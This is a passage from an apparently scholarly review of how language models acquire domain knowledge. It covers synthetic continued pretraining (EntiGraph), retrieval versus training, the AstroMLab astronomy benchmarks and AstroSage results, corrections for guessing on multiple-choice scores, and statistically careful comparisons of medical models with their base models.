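Another approach is to change the documents. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used a method called EntiGraph to have a language model write a large, varied body of text about a small set of documents. They then trained on that text instead of the original documents.

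1. A language model reads a document and lists its main entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. For each pair and each group of three entities, the model receives the document again and writes a text about how they are related in it.
3. The group applies CPT to another model using all these texts, with some general text as replay.

A model might list five entities from the abstract on dwarf galaxies: dwarf galaxies, black hole mass, velocity dispersion, the Virgo cluster and the loss of gas. These make ten pairs and ten groups of three, so EntiGraph would produce 20 texts. One text might start with the Virgo cluster and end with the light black holes, and another might do the reverse. The same fact would then appear in different wording, next to different facts and in both orders, as the biography and reversal experiments suggest it should. The number of texts grows quickly with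 the number of entities. Thirty entities make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

Yang and colleagues tried this on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. They used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to generate 455 million tokens of text from these sources, 350 times the original amount, and trained Llama 3 8B on that text for two passes. They then tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions named the article and its author, but the model had to answer without seeing the article.

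| Llama 3 8B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training, closed-book | 39.5% |
| After EntiGraph, closed-book | 56.2% |
| No further training, with retrieval | 60.4% |
| After EntiGraph, with retrieval | 62.6% |

EntiGraph gave 80% of the improvement that came from retrieval, in which a search program put passages from the articles into the prompt. Using both did slightly better than using either alone. Training on the original articles made the model worse. Training on paraphrases helped, but the score rose so slowly that the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens. With EntiGraph, each doubling of the synthetic text added about the same number of points, up to 455 million tokens.

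It may seem odd that a model can learn more from text that contains no new information. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model, in which training stores only the relations that a text states outright. If one sentence connects A with B and another connects B with C, the trained model knows both relations but not the one between A and C. A synthetic text about A and C states it. After $t$ such texts, the share of relations that the model knows is roughly

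$$\mathrm{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1-\sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right).$$

Here $p$ is the share of relations that the original documents state, $\mu(k)$ is the proportion of missing relations of type $k$, and $a_k$ is the chance that any one text supplies a relation of that type. Relations with a higher $a_k$ tend to appear sooner. The curve levels off at $p + C$, where $C$ depends on how many pairs of entities a chain of stated relations connects. In this model, EntiGraph can add only what a document implies. For example, if an abstract doesn't describe how the observers corrected for rotation, generating more texts about it won't teach the correction.

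### The cost of expanding an abstract corpus

At EntiGraph's expansion factor of 350, AstroLLaMA's 95 million tokens of abstracts would grow to 33 billion, about twice the text that went into Prospero. A language model would first have to generate those tokens, which would cost \$33,000 at one dollar per million tokens or \$330,000 at ten dollars. At AstroSage-8B's training speed, two passes over the expanded text would then take about 150,000 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the continued pretraining of AstroSage-70B. Expanding AstroSage-8B's full papers by the same factor would give about 1.2 trillion tokens, more than half as many as LLaMA-2 was trained on.

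The same factor would also be excessive for abstracts. Yang's documents averaged about 5,000 tokens, whereas the median abstract has 291 and may contain five entities. Multiplying its length by 350 would give about 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel. If EntiGraph wrote 20 texts of 500 tokens for each abstract, the factor would be 34 and the corpus would grow to about 3.3 billion tokens, the size of AstroSage-8B's corpus of full papers. An astronomy group could therefore spend the same training time on the papers themselves, which include what the abstracts leave out. However, the papers would state most of their results in only a few ways, and nobody has compared the two options.

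### Explanations instead of paraphrases

EntiGraph's texts vary both their wording and their approach to the material. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They collected 12 computer science papers, 12 American court opinions and 12 medical case reports that were too recent for their models to have seen. A language model then wrote about each document in the style of a textbook chapter, a blog post and an exchange on a question-and-answer site. Lee and colleagues call these texts auxiliary views. For comparison, they trained other models on the documents alone or on the documents with nine paraphrases of each. Every model received the same number of tokens about the documents, so adding auxiliary views meant repeating the originals less often.

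They tested factual recall and inference separately. A factual question comes from a single sentence in a document. An inference question requires the model to combine stated facts to reach a conclusion the document does not state. The scores below are for multiple-choice questions and come from the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, an open model, under conditions close to its original pretraining.

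| Training text | Factual recall | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Documents | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Documents and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Documents, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Without auxiliary views, the model became slightly better at recalling facts but hardly any better at inference. Adding the views raised its inference score by 7.5 points (about 24 of the 322 questions) and its factual recall score by about three points.

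The difference is clearer when the model has to complete a sentence without answer options. Training only on auxiliary views made the correct ending of an inference sentence about nine times as probable as training on the documents alone did. It made the correct ending of a factual sentence only about a seventh as probable, because those endings were exact phrases from the originals. The mixture of documents, paraphrases and views did best on factual sentences. An astronomy group that wants a model to use the relation between black hole mass and velocity dispersion should therefore add explanations of it to the training data, but keep the paper there too if the exact exponent matters.

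The advantage was small or absent in a model with a billion weights and grew with model size up to 32 billion, the largest in the study. It hardly depended on which model wrote the views. The best factual score came from views by gpt-oss-20B, a small open model with less knowledge of the subjects than any other model that Lee and colleagues used to write views. This makes it unlikely that the benefit came from a stronger model adding its own knowledge. The target phrases also appeared less often in the auxiliary views than in the originals or paraphrases, so the views did not help simply by repeating the answers.

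Paraphrases helped mainly when training batches were small, apparently by keeping the model from overfitting to repeated text. In large batches, the general text had the same effect. This may explain why Allen-Zhu and Li, who used small batches, gained so much from paraphrasing.

Auxiliary views also require less generated text than EntiGraph, about eight times the length of the originals compared with 350 times. The difference in training is smaller, because Lee and colleagues repeated the material until the model had processed almost 200 tokens for every token of the originals, compared with 700 for EntiGraph's two passes.

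Lee and colleagues also tested whether it helps to teach a model the background that a paper assumes. For each document, they had a language model write textbook chapters on that background, leaving out the document's own findings. As an alternative, they added the works that the document cites. Both helped when added to the usual training, but the results were mixed when they replaced some of the paraphrasing to keep the total the same. The table shows how much the log-probability of the correct ending rose, averaged over the computer science papers and court opinions.

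| Added to the documents | Factual recall | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| More repetition and paraphrase | 7.35 | 3.95 |
| Background chapters | 6.68 | 3.97 |
| Cited works | 6.87 | 3.88 |

Background chapters reduced the model's factual recall somewhat and left inference about the same. Lee and colleagues conclude that background helps more with inference and cited works help more with facts, but these differences are small. They note that the cited works contain the factual answers about twice as often as the background chapters do. The case for including textbooks in a corpus like AstroSage's is therefore reasonable, but weaker than the case for explaining the papers themselves.

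### Training against retrieval

People who train a model on new papers want it to learn them, keep what it already knew and judge later work sensibly. *ScienceMeter*, by Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), measures all three. They collected 15,444 papers from ten fields in sets of three on related subjects: an old paper the model had probably seen, one published after its training, and a still later one that represented future work. For each paper, a language model wrote one claim that the paper supports and one that it doesn't.

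The model has to say which claims a paper supports. Wang's group counts an answer only if the model is confident, which they judge partly by whether it gives the same answer when they rephrase the question. Preservation is the share of correct answers about old papers that remain correct after the update. Acquisition is the share of claims from new papers that go from unknown to correct. Projection is the same share for claims from later papers, which the model has to judge without knowing the title.

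They compared training on the abstracts of the new papers with putting the relevant abstract in the prompt. The table gives the results for computer science. "Wrong" means the model went from unsure to confidently wrong.

| Model and method | Old claims kept | New claims: right / wrong | Later claims: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, CPT | 85.0% | 37.3% / 29.9% | 34.5% / 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CPT then questions | 86.3% | 38.9% / 28.3% | 24.1% / 34.6% |
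| Llama 3.1 8B, questions then CPT | 59.0% | 64.2% / 26.8% | 44.9% / 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abstract in prompt | 68.6% | 43.2% / 50.8% | 48.3% / 38.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B, CPT | 89.4% | 18.7% / 40.7% | 16.6% / 19.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B, CPT then questions | 89.5% | 20.3% / 35.6% | 13.8% / 17.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B, questions then CPT | 89.4% | 17.0% / 39.9% | 17.6% / 16.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B, abstract in prompt | 99.1% | 57.7% / 3.3% | 35.3% / 49.1% |

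The larger model did far better with the abstract in the prompt than with training. Each form of training made it confidently wrong about new claims roughly twice as often as it made it right. The smaller model learned more from training, especially with Jiang's order of questions before documents. But it then lost 41% of its correct answers about old papers, and the order gave the larger model no advantage.

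The results for later claims are weak evidence of foresight. Each claim has only two possible answers, and the larger model got fewer than half right when the prompt included an abstract. The smaller model's percentages are consistent with a sample of only 29 claims, so a ten-point difference is about three claims.

In a harder task, the model had to come up with a claim that a given paper supports. Putting the new paper's abstract in the prompt again worked best for new papers, where the smaller model scored 84.4%, compared with 53.1% with CPT. On old papers, though, the smaller model kept only 14.4% of its correct answers. Its weights hadn't changed, so it can't have forgotten them. It probably described the newer paper, whose abstract was in the prompt, instead of the old one the test asked about. A search program that finds the right paper would avoid most of these errors.

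ScienceMeter's comparison favored retrieval, however. It trained on each abstract for a single pass, in a single wording and with LoRA, which earlier experiments suggest is a poor way to teach facts. For retrieval, it always supplied the right abstract, so no search was needed. EntiGraph used a much better training method, and retrieval still scored four points higher. Its search was also easy because each question named the article, and the search program found the right one 99.6% of the time.

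A physicist's question rarely names a paper. In *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics*, Kumar and Kumar (2026) describe a system that has to find the relevant papers among the titles and abstracts of 253,606. A small model turns each abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that related papers get similar lists, and does the same with the question. The program ranks the papers by similarity and, separately, by matching keywords, and then combines the two ranks:

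$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{similarity}}} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{keywords}}}.$$

A paper ranked third in both lists scores 0.032, higher than the 0.023 for a paper ranked first in one list and hundredth in the other. Another model then reads each of the best candidates together with the question and reorders them. Finally, a language model drops the irrelevant ones and writes a short report with references.

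To add a new paper, the program only has to compute one more list of numbers and update the keyword index. Kumar and Kumar consider it impractical to keep retraining a model on the new papers that appear every day. They search only titles and abstracts, which they think are enough for an overview of a topic.

Training may still have an advantage when an answer depends on many papers at once, since a prompt holds only a few. In one example from Yang and colleagues, their EntiGraph model, after instruction tuning, compared an author's views in two articles, although none of the synthetic texts had covered both. This single example is thin evidence, and the study could not measure how often such comparisons succeed because each of its multiple-choice questions concerned only one article.

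## Multiple-choice gains in astronomy

Astronomers have mostly tested their models with multiple-choice questions, which measure whether a model can recognise a right answer. A program can grade thousands of them quickly, and they can cover the whole field. The first astronomy models did worse on such questions than the general models they came from. Later ones did clearly better, and this reversal is the main evidence that the two-stage recipe can teach a model astronomy.

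### Questions from sixty years of reviews

Ting, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) made the first large test of this kind in *AstroMLab 1*. They took 885 articles published between 1963 and 2023 in the *Annual Review of Astronomy and Astrophysics*, which invites leading astronomers to sum up a subfield in about 40 pages. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that could process a whole article at once, wrote five questions about each article, with four options and one right answer per question. The resulting set of 4,425 questions is called AstroMLab-1.

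Gemini was told to write questions that make sense without the article and to keep the four options about equally long, because it tended to make the right one the longest. It also had to explain each answer and cite the passages that support it, and astronomers checked a sample. One question asks why bright quasars become rarer at redshifts above 5, roughly the first billion years of the universe. The correct answer is a shortage of massive black hole seeds. The other options are slower star formation, neutral hydrogen that hides the light, and a higher metallicity that makes accretion less efficient.

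To get a human score, two experts from the AstroSage team each answered about a hundred questions without looking anything up, and both got about 68%. They spent only 30 seconds on each question, and the questions cover every branch of astronomy, so the score doesn't measure how well a specialist would do in their own subfield.

The team later used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to remove questions that depend on the contents of a specific paper and to reword others that mentioned a paper unnecessarily. This left 3,846 questions. Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable because most models do better on the smaller one.

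### Three ways to score a model

The same model can get very different scores on the same questions, depending on how it has to answer. *AstroMLab 2* used three methods.

The conversational test prompts an instruct model to act as an expert in astrophysics, explain its reasoning and give its answer in a fixed format. A program then extracts the answer letter. When that fails, about 1% of the time, GPT-4o infers the chosen option from the explanation.

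The other two methods use next-token prediction. The prompt gives two solved examples, then the question, its four options and the word "Answer:". A program looks up the probability of each letter as the next token and takes the highest as the model's choice:

$$\hat a = \underset{a\,\in\,\{A,B,C,D\}}{\arg\max}\; p(a \mid \text{prompt}).$$

This test works on both base and instruct models, so the team could evaluate each model the same way before and after supervised fine-tuning.

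Comparing the scores helps to show why a specialised model does badly. If the base model's score drops, CPT caused the loss. If that score doesn't drop but the instruct model's next-token score is lower, SFT caused it. If only the conversation score is low, the model still ranks the right letter first but fails to give it in a written answer.

| Model | Base model, next token | Instruct model, next token | Instruct model, in conversation |
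|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 51.3% | 62.6% | 50.3% |
| AstroLLaMA (abstracts) | 43.5% | – | – |
| AstroLLaMA-Chat (abstracts, introductions, conclusions) | 44.3% | 47.2% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.0% | 73.6% | 72.9% |
| AstroLLaMA-3-8B (abstracts, introductions, conclusions) | 71.9% | 68.4% | 61.8% |
| AstroLLaMA-3-8B (summaries) | 72.3% | 70.9% | 69.0% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 73.9% | 71.4% | 70.7% |
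| AstroLLaMA-2-70B (abstracts, introductions, conclusions) | 76.0% | 75.4% | 64.7% |

### Where the early models lost points

Continued pretraining on abstracts lowered AstroLLaMA's score from 51.3% to 43.5%, or about 345 fewer correct answers, although it also cut the model's perplexity on abstracts by around 30%. Adding introductions and conclusions to the training text made little difference.

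For the models with 8 billion weights, CPT barely changed the scores and SFT lowered them. The version trained on abstracts, introductions and conclusions dropped from 71.9% to 68.4% on the next-token test after SFT, and scored 61.8% in conversation. The 70-billion-weight model gained 2.1 points from CPT and kept most of that gain after SFT, but in conversation it scored 64.7%, six points below Meta's instruct model. *AstroMLab 2* concludes that the model still had the knowledge but had become worse at following instructions, and attributes this to the small set of fine-tuning conversations.

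This reasoning assumes that the next-token score measures what a model has learned about astronomy, which LLaMA-2 7B gives some reason to doubt. After Meta's fine-tuning, it chose the right letter for 500 more questions than the base model, but the fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught it 500 facts about astrophysics. More probably, the base model was bad at expressing its choice as a letter. Abstracts contain no lists of lettered options, so continued pretraining on them may have weakened that skill further. The 7.8-point drop may therefore overstate how much astronomy AstroLLaMA lost, just as BERT's blank-filling score overstated how many facts it had lost.

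The larger model's gain of 2.1 points amounts to 93 more correct answers. If the two scores came from separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 points, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. Because both models answered the same questions, the true uncertainty is probably smaller.

*AstroMLab 2* suggests that the gain came from the model's size, but this is less certain because no run varied size alone. The 70-billion-weight model belonged to the older LLaMA-2 family, which had trained on much less text than Llama 3 and may have seen fewer astronomy papers. It also trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, four times as long as those for the 8-billion-weight models.

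### The reversal with AstroSage

Two months after these results, in November 2024, the same community released AstroSage-8B. It scored 80.9% on the original 4,425 questions, eight points above the 72.9% that de Haan and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 8B. The model card, AstroMLab's *AstroSage-Llama-3.1-8B*, lists Llama at 73.7%, which makes the gain about seven points.

Several things had changed since AstroLLaMA-3-8B, and the team tested few of them separately.

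| What changed | AstroLLaMA-3-8B | AstroSage-8B | Evidence on its separate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Both score 72.9% in conversation |
| Text for CPT | Parts or summaries of papers | Full papers, textbooks, Wikipedia | Full papers alone did not help in early trials |
| Sequence length | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens | None |
| Passes in CPT | 1 | 2 | None |
| Fine-tuning data | About 30,000 conversations | 8.8 million astronomy questions, plus general data | A larger question set stopped the losses from SFT, but no scores accompany the claim |
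| Merge with Meta's model | No | Yes | It improved answering, apparently not knowledge |

*AstroMLab 2* reports the early trials with full papers as a preliminary finding. It adds that more carefully chosen text from outside arXiv did raise the score of an 8-billion-weight model. If that is right, the textbooks and encyclopedia articles may have contributed more than their small number suggests, but the team has not published a comparison of AstroSage with and without them. It also has not reported a version that skipped CPT, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from training on papers and how much from training on the 8.8 million questions written from them.

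De Haan and colleagues have a control for general fine-tuning, a model that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trained from the same Llama base on a public collection of instructions. AstroSage-8B used a filtered version of that collection. The control had no astronomy training, so comparing it with AstroSage before the merge should show what the astronomy training adds. But the team doesn't use the control to explain the astronomy gain. They use it to judge general abilities, such as following instructions, where it did worse than the finished AstroSage. The comparison also could not separate the effects of the two stages, because the control had neither CPT on astronomy nor the astronomy questions.

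AstroSage-70B also showed a gain in 2025, scoring 89.0% on the reduced set of 3,846 questions, compared with 82.5% for Llama 3.1 70B. AstroSage-8B gained almost as much on the same questions, with 81.9% against 75.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 89.4%, but its lead over AstroSage-70B is about 15 questions, which is less than the standard error of either score.

De Haan and colleagues list scores for 119 models, including Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta made from the same base model as Llama 3.1 70B but with newer general fine-tuning. It scored 82.6%, only 0.1 points more than Llama 3.1 70B. The newer fine-tuning thus did almost nothing for this test, so AstroSage's gain of 6.5 points very probably comes from its astronomy training. Llama 3.1 405B, with almost six times as many weights as AstroSage-70B, reached only 85.8%.

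AstroSage-8B's claimed parity with GPT-4o has held up less well. The published article's title refers to "GPT-4o level performance", and on the original questions AstroSage-8B scored 80.9% and GPT-4o scored 80.4%. On the reduced set, AstroSage-8B scored 81.9% and GPT-4o scored 85.1%.

If discarding the 579 questions had been the only change, the scores would imply that AstroSage-8B answered about 74% of them correctly, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 54% for Llama 3.1 8B. AstroSage's advantage would then have been largest on questions about the contents of a particular paper, which would suggest that it had learned details of the literature that general models lacked. This evidence is weak because the team also reworded some of the remaining questions, used a simpler prompt, and may have tested a newer version of GPT-4o.

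### Correcting for guesses

Ting and colleagues chose not to correct their scores for lucky guesses, because they wanted figures that readers could take literally. The correction is simple. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s-0.25}{0.75}.$$

In their review of 21 scoring rules, *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023) trace the rule behind this formula to 1924. In their version, examiners subtract $W/(n-1)$ from the number of right answers, where $W$ is the number of wrong answers and $n$ is the number of options. With four options and no skipped questions, dividing the result by the number of questions gives exactly $k$.

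| Model | Questions | Score $s$ | Corrected score $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, base | 4,425 | 51.3% | 35.1% |
| AstroLLaMA, base | 4,425 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| LLaMA-2 70B, base | 4,425 | 73.9% | 65.2% |
| AstroLLaMA-2-70B, base | 4,425 | 76.0% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,846 | 75.7% | 67.6% |
| AstroSage-8B | 3,846 | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,846 | 82.5% | 76.7% |
| AstroSage-70B | 3,846 | 89.0% | 85.3% |
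| GPT-5.2 | 3,846 | 89.4% | 85.9% |

The correction increases every difference by a third and leaves the ranking unchanged. AstroSage-70B's lead over Llama grows from 6.5 to 8.7 points. AstroLLaMA's drop from LLaMA-2 7B looks much worse, because it is 30% of LLaMA-2 7B's corrected score.

But $k$ is the share of known answers only if a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. As Kanzow and colleagues point out, most examinees have partial knowledge and make informed guesses. A model that knew none of the answers but could always rule out two options would score 50%, close to LLaMA-2 7B's 51.3%, and the formula would put its share of known answers at a third. The formula can also understate what a model knows, because a model with a firm misconception does worse than a blind guesser on the questions it affects.

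Gains can also come from partial knowledge. Suppose that Llama 3.1 70B knows the answer to 65% of the questions and can narrow each of the others down to two options. It would then score 82.5%, which is its actual score. If training on astronomy raises its accuracy on the others from 50% to 69%, its score rises to 89%. Its corrected score would rise by almost nine points, even though it might not have learned any new answer well enough to state it without options. A better sense of which answer is plausible is useful to an astronomer, but it is not the same as recalling 9% more of the answers.

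### From a score to knowledge

Researchers sometimes treat it as established that astronomy models know the subject. *An astronomical question answering dataset for evaluating large language models* (2025) says that models including AstroLLaMA "are deemed to have substantial knowledge of astronomy" because they do well at classifying and generating text. AstroLLaMA had by then scored eight points below LLaMA-2 on AstroMLab-1. The evidence is better for the AstroSage models, which beat the corresponding Llama models on astronomy questions, but it is unclear how much that result shows about their knowledge.

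De Haan and colleagues kept the review articles out of AstroSage's training text so that the test would measure "genuine comprehension" rather than memory of the source. The model therefore couldn't copy an answer from the review itself, but it could still have memorised the answer from other texts, because a review summarises papers and the training text includes most of the recent ones. If dozens of those papers state that massive black hole seeds were scarce in the early universe, a model can pick the right option in the quasar question without drawing its own conclusion. For older reviews, whose source papers were published before the paper collection begins in 2007, the model could have learned the answers from textbooks.

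That weakens the claim about comprehension, but it doesn't matter if the aim is to find out whether a model has learned the literature, since astronomers also learn most of what they know by reading. Splitting the gain by the date of the review would help show where the answers came from. A larger gain on recent reviews would suggest that they came from the papers. If the gain were just as large on reviews from the 1970s, the source would more likely be textbooks or an improvement in answering questions generally.

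The fine-tuning questions raise a more difficult problem, because some may well match a test question almost word for word. AstroSage-8B trained on 8.8 million of them, about 2,000 for every question in the test. Language models had written them from the astronomical literature, and like Gemini's questions, they had to make sense without the paper. One is about what feedback from active black holes does to the hot gas in galaxies, while a test question is about why cosmologists calibrate their models of feedback. Those two are different questions, but De Haan and colleagues do not describe a search for closer matches.

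Practice on similar questions can raise a score even when none of them match the test questions, as it did in Jiang's experiments with film articles. The model may still have learned the facts, but perhaps in a form that works best for questions of this type. Removing the answer options would show whether the model can also recall the facts, but someone would then have to grade thousands of free answers.

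### Cues and faulty questions

Some questions contain clues to their own answers. One is about the main advantage of weak gravitational lensing, in which the gravity of foreground matter distorts the images of distant galaxies, over methods "that rely on the distribution of light". The correct option is that lensing measures all the mass "rather than just the distribution of luminous matter". A reader who has never heard of lensing could pick it, because it completes the contrast in the question. Making the options equally long does not remove this kind of clue. If a model were given only the options, a score well above 25% would suggest that the options contain clues. This test would miss clues like the one in the lensing question, which depend on the question's wording.

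Both models in a paired comparison can use the cues, so the cues alone do not explain AstroSage's gain. They could contribute if training made AstroSage better at spotting them. Language models wrote both the answers in its fine-tuning data and the options in the test, so AstroSage may have learned how such models tend to phrase a right answer, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

Other questions have doubtful answers. One from a 1971 review asks for the most likely initial mass of a star that becomes a planetary nebula, a shell of gas that a dying star throws off. The official answer is between 1.0 and 1.5 times the mass of the Sun. Astronomers now think that stars of up to about eight solar masses can form one. The official answer is still defensible because lighter stars are more common, but a model trained on recent papers might reasonably be uncertain.

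Ting and colleagues acknowledge that some questions are vague or out of date, and describe the scores as a lower limit for that reason. Such questions do lower a model's score when its correct answer doesn't match the answer key. But cues and lucky guesses raise scores, so the true figure could be higher or lower than the reported one.

Their other replies are stronger. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 77.6% on the questions it had written, below GPT-4o (80.4%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (85.0%), so writing them can't have given it a large advantage. Models that are stronger in general also tended to score higher, which would not happen if most of the answers were wrong. When a researcher looked at dozens of questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had missed, most of the official answers seemed correct. These checks show that the test separates strong models from weak ones, but not whether strong models do better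 because they know more astronomy or because they are better at ruling out implausible options.

AstroMLab-1's builders describe it as mainly a test of recall. Most models that can reason step by step before answering scored no higher with this mode switched on. A gain on the benchmark is therefore little evidence that a model can use a fact in a calculation. De Haan and colleagues expect general models to keep an advantage in complex mathematical reasoning.

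### Little room at the top

Faulty questions make up a larger share of a model's errors as its score rises. If 3% of the answers in the key were wrong and good models always missed those questions, they would account for 17% of Llama 3.1 70B's errors and 27% of AstroSage-70B's. Even an astronomer who answered every question correctly would be marked at 97%.

The best models score within 1.4 points of one another. Gemini 3.0 Flash leads with 90.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 89.4%, AstroSage-70B and Claude 4.5 Opus with 89.0% each, and Gemini 3.0 Pro with 88.9%. Each score has a standard error of about half a point, so the gaps are too small to rank the models reliably. AstroSage-70B is much cheaper to run. Its builders estimate that processing the whole astronomy section of arXiv would cost about \$1,000 with AstroSage-70B and \$10,000 with Gemini 3.0 Flash.

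The limited room for improvement also makes it harder to repeat the experiment with a better starting model. If the same training again added 6.5 points, a model that started at 90% would reach 96.5%, almost the maximum of 97% if 3% of the answer key is wrong. A smaller gain could mean that the model had little left to learn from the papers, or only that the test had too few sound questions left to show what it had learned.

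## Comparisons with the unadapted model in medicine and other sciences

AstroSage-70B scores 6.5 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B, but the two models also differ in their fine-tuning, so the gap doesn't show how much the papers contributed. Medical researchers have made more careful comparisons, and a few groups in other sciences have trained a second model in the same way but without continued pretraining (CPT).

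### What a fair comparison needs

To show what specialised training adds, a model should be compared with the exact model it was trained from. Jeong and colleagues found that developers of medical models often used models of a different design or size instead, for example comparing a medical version of Llama 2 with GPT-4. The result of such a comparison depends as much on the original Llama 2 as on the medical training.

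Each model also needs a prompt that suits it, because small changes in layout can change a score, and the best layout for one model is rarely the best for another. Jeong and colleagues drew ten prompt formats at random, added a default one, and combined each with ten sets of three solved examples. They tried all 110 combinations on each model, using questions that were not in the test, and then used that model's best combination for the test. For medical models whose developers recommended a format, the team used that format and varied only the examples.

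Finally, the difference has to be larger than chance would produce. Suppose that a test has $n = 100$ questions. The medical model gets $b = 6$ right that its base model misses, and the base model gets $c = 2$ right that the medical model misses. The medical model leads by four points, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,} = 0.028,$$

or 2.8 points. The 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Jeong and colleagues estimated such intervals by resampling. They drew questions from the test at random, with repeats, until they had as many as in the original, computed the difference between the two models, and did this 10,000 times. They counted a win or a loss only if the 95% interval excluded zero, and a tie otherwise.

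Two models can tie under this rule even when one is better, because nine of the medical tests have between 100 and 310 questions, too few to reliably detect a gain of two or three points.

### Ten medical models

The first version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), covered seven medical models and 13 sets of text questions, mostly exam-style. With three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons and lost 38.2%. The 2025 extension covered ten models and added questions about clinical notes, which doctors write about their patients. It also tested each model after fine-tuning it on the training questions for a given test. The 2025 paper reports 22 text datasets but lists 21.

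The table gives the extended results. The numbers of comparisons depend on which models and tests Jeong and colleagues left out. For example, they excluded three models from the knowledge questions because those models had already been trained on these questions.

| Questions | Condition | Comparisons | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples | 89 | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
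| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 89 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | After fine-tuning | 26 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | No examples | 75 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Clinical notes | After fine-tuning | 75 | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The worst result was on clinical notes, with losses in 17 of 30 comparisons (56.7%). Only three tests remained there, because most of the notes were too long to fit three examples into the prompt. One test involves judging whether a statement follows from a note, and the other two involve working out what an abbreviation in a note stands for.

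Many of the medical models' losses on knowledge questions reflect trouble giving an answer. In the main test, a model wrote freely and a program looked for the right option in its text. When Jeong and colleagues let the models output only an option letter, losses with three examples fell from 38.2% to 14.6%. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost all eight comparisons on clinical notes when it wrote freely, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. It won four of them when restricted to letters. The early astronomy models had a similar problem in conversation. The medical models' wins on knowledge questions changed less under the restriction, rising from 9.0% to 16.9% without examples and falling from 12.4% to 11.2% with three, so the free-form test understated the benefit of adaptation modestly at most.

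The prompt format can also exaggerate a medical model's advantage. Without examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B won seven of eight comparisons on clinical notes against Llama 2 70B, the base model it was built from. Clinical-Camel's training included conversations, whereas Llama 2 70B had not been trained to follow instructions, so some of those wins probably came from having learned to respond to a question. With examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel won none of the three comparisons that were possible.

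### How one prompt changed the result

Clinical-Camel-70B's results against Llama 2 70B also depended on the prompt. On one set of clinical knowledge questions, Clinical-Camel did best with the word "Question" between pairs of asterisks and followed by an equals sign, while Llama 2 70B did best with three hash signs before the word and a colon after it. The two prompts gave identical instructions, though their solved examples could differ. When each model used its own best prompt, Clinical-Camel won none of 11 comparisons on medical knowledge and lost four. When both used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, it won six and lost none.

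Jeong and colleagues then made the comparison in the least careful way, using one prompt tuned for the medical model and counting any difference in score as a win or a loss. Without examples in the prompt, the medical models won 74.2% of the comparisons on medical knowledge, up from 9.0%. Some of that increase comes from eliminating ties, which had made up more than half of the results. None of the nine projects behind the text and image models in the study had tested its gains for statistical significance, and three had not compared their model with its base model at all.

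The astronomers' results are less vulnerable to this problem, because their gain of 6.5 points is several times its standard error. But they did not search for the best prompt for each model, so a small part of the gain could come from the prompt format.

### What fine-tuning brought out

After fine-tuning on the test's training questions, the medical models won 14 of 26 comparisons with their base models on medical knowledge and never did significantly worse. The average gain was 1.6 percentage points, or about 20 more correct answers on a test of 1,273 licensing exam questions.

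Only some of the ten models had trained mainly on papers. Others had trained on exam questions and conversations, and the developers of two did not disclose their data. The four models below trained mostly on PubMed articles, and the two called Meditron also trained on clinical guidelines.

| Medical model | Starting model | Three examples: wins / ties / losses | After fine-tuning: wins / ties / losses |
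|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 / 9 / 4 | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 0 / 3 / 10 | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0 / 1 / 12 | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 6 / 7 / 0 | 2 / 2 / 0 |

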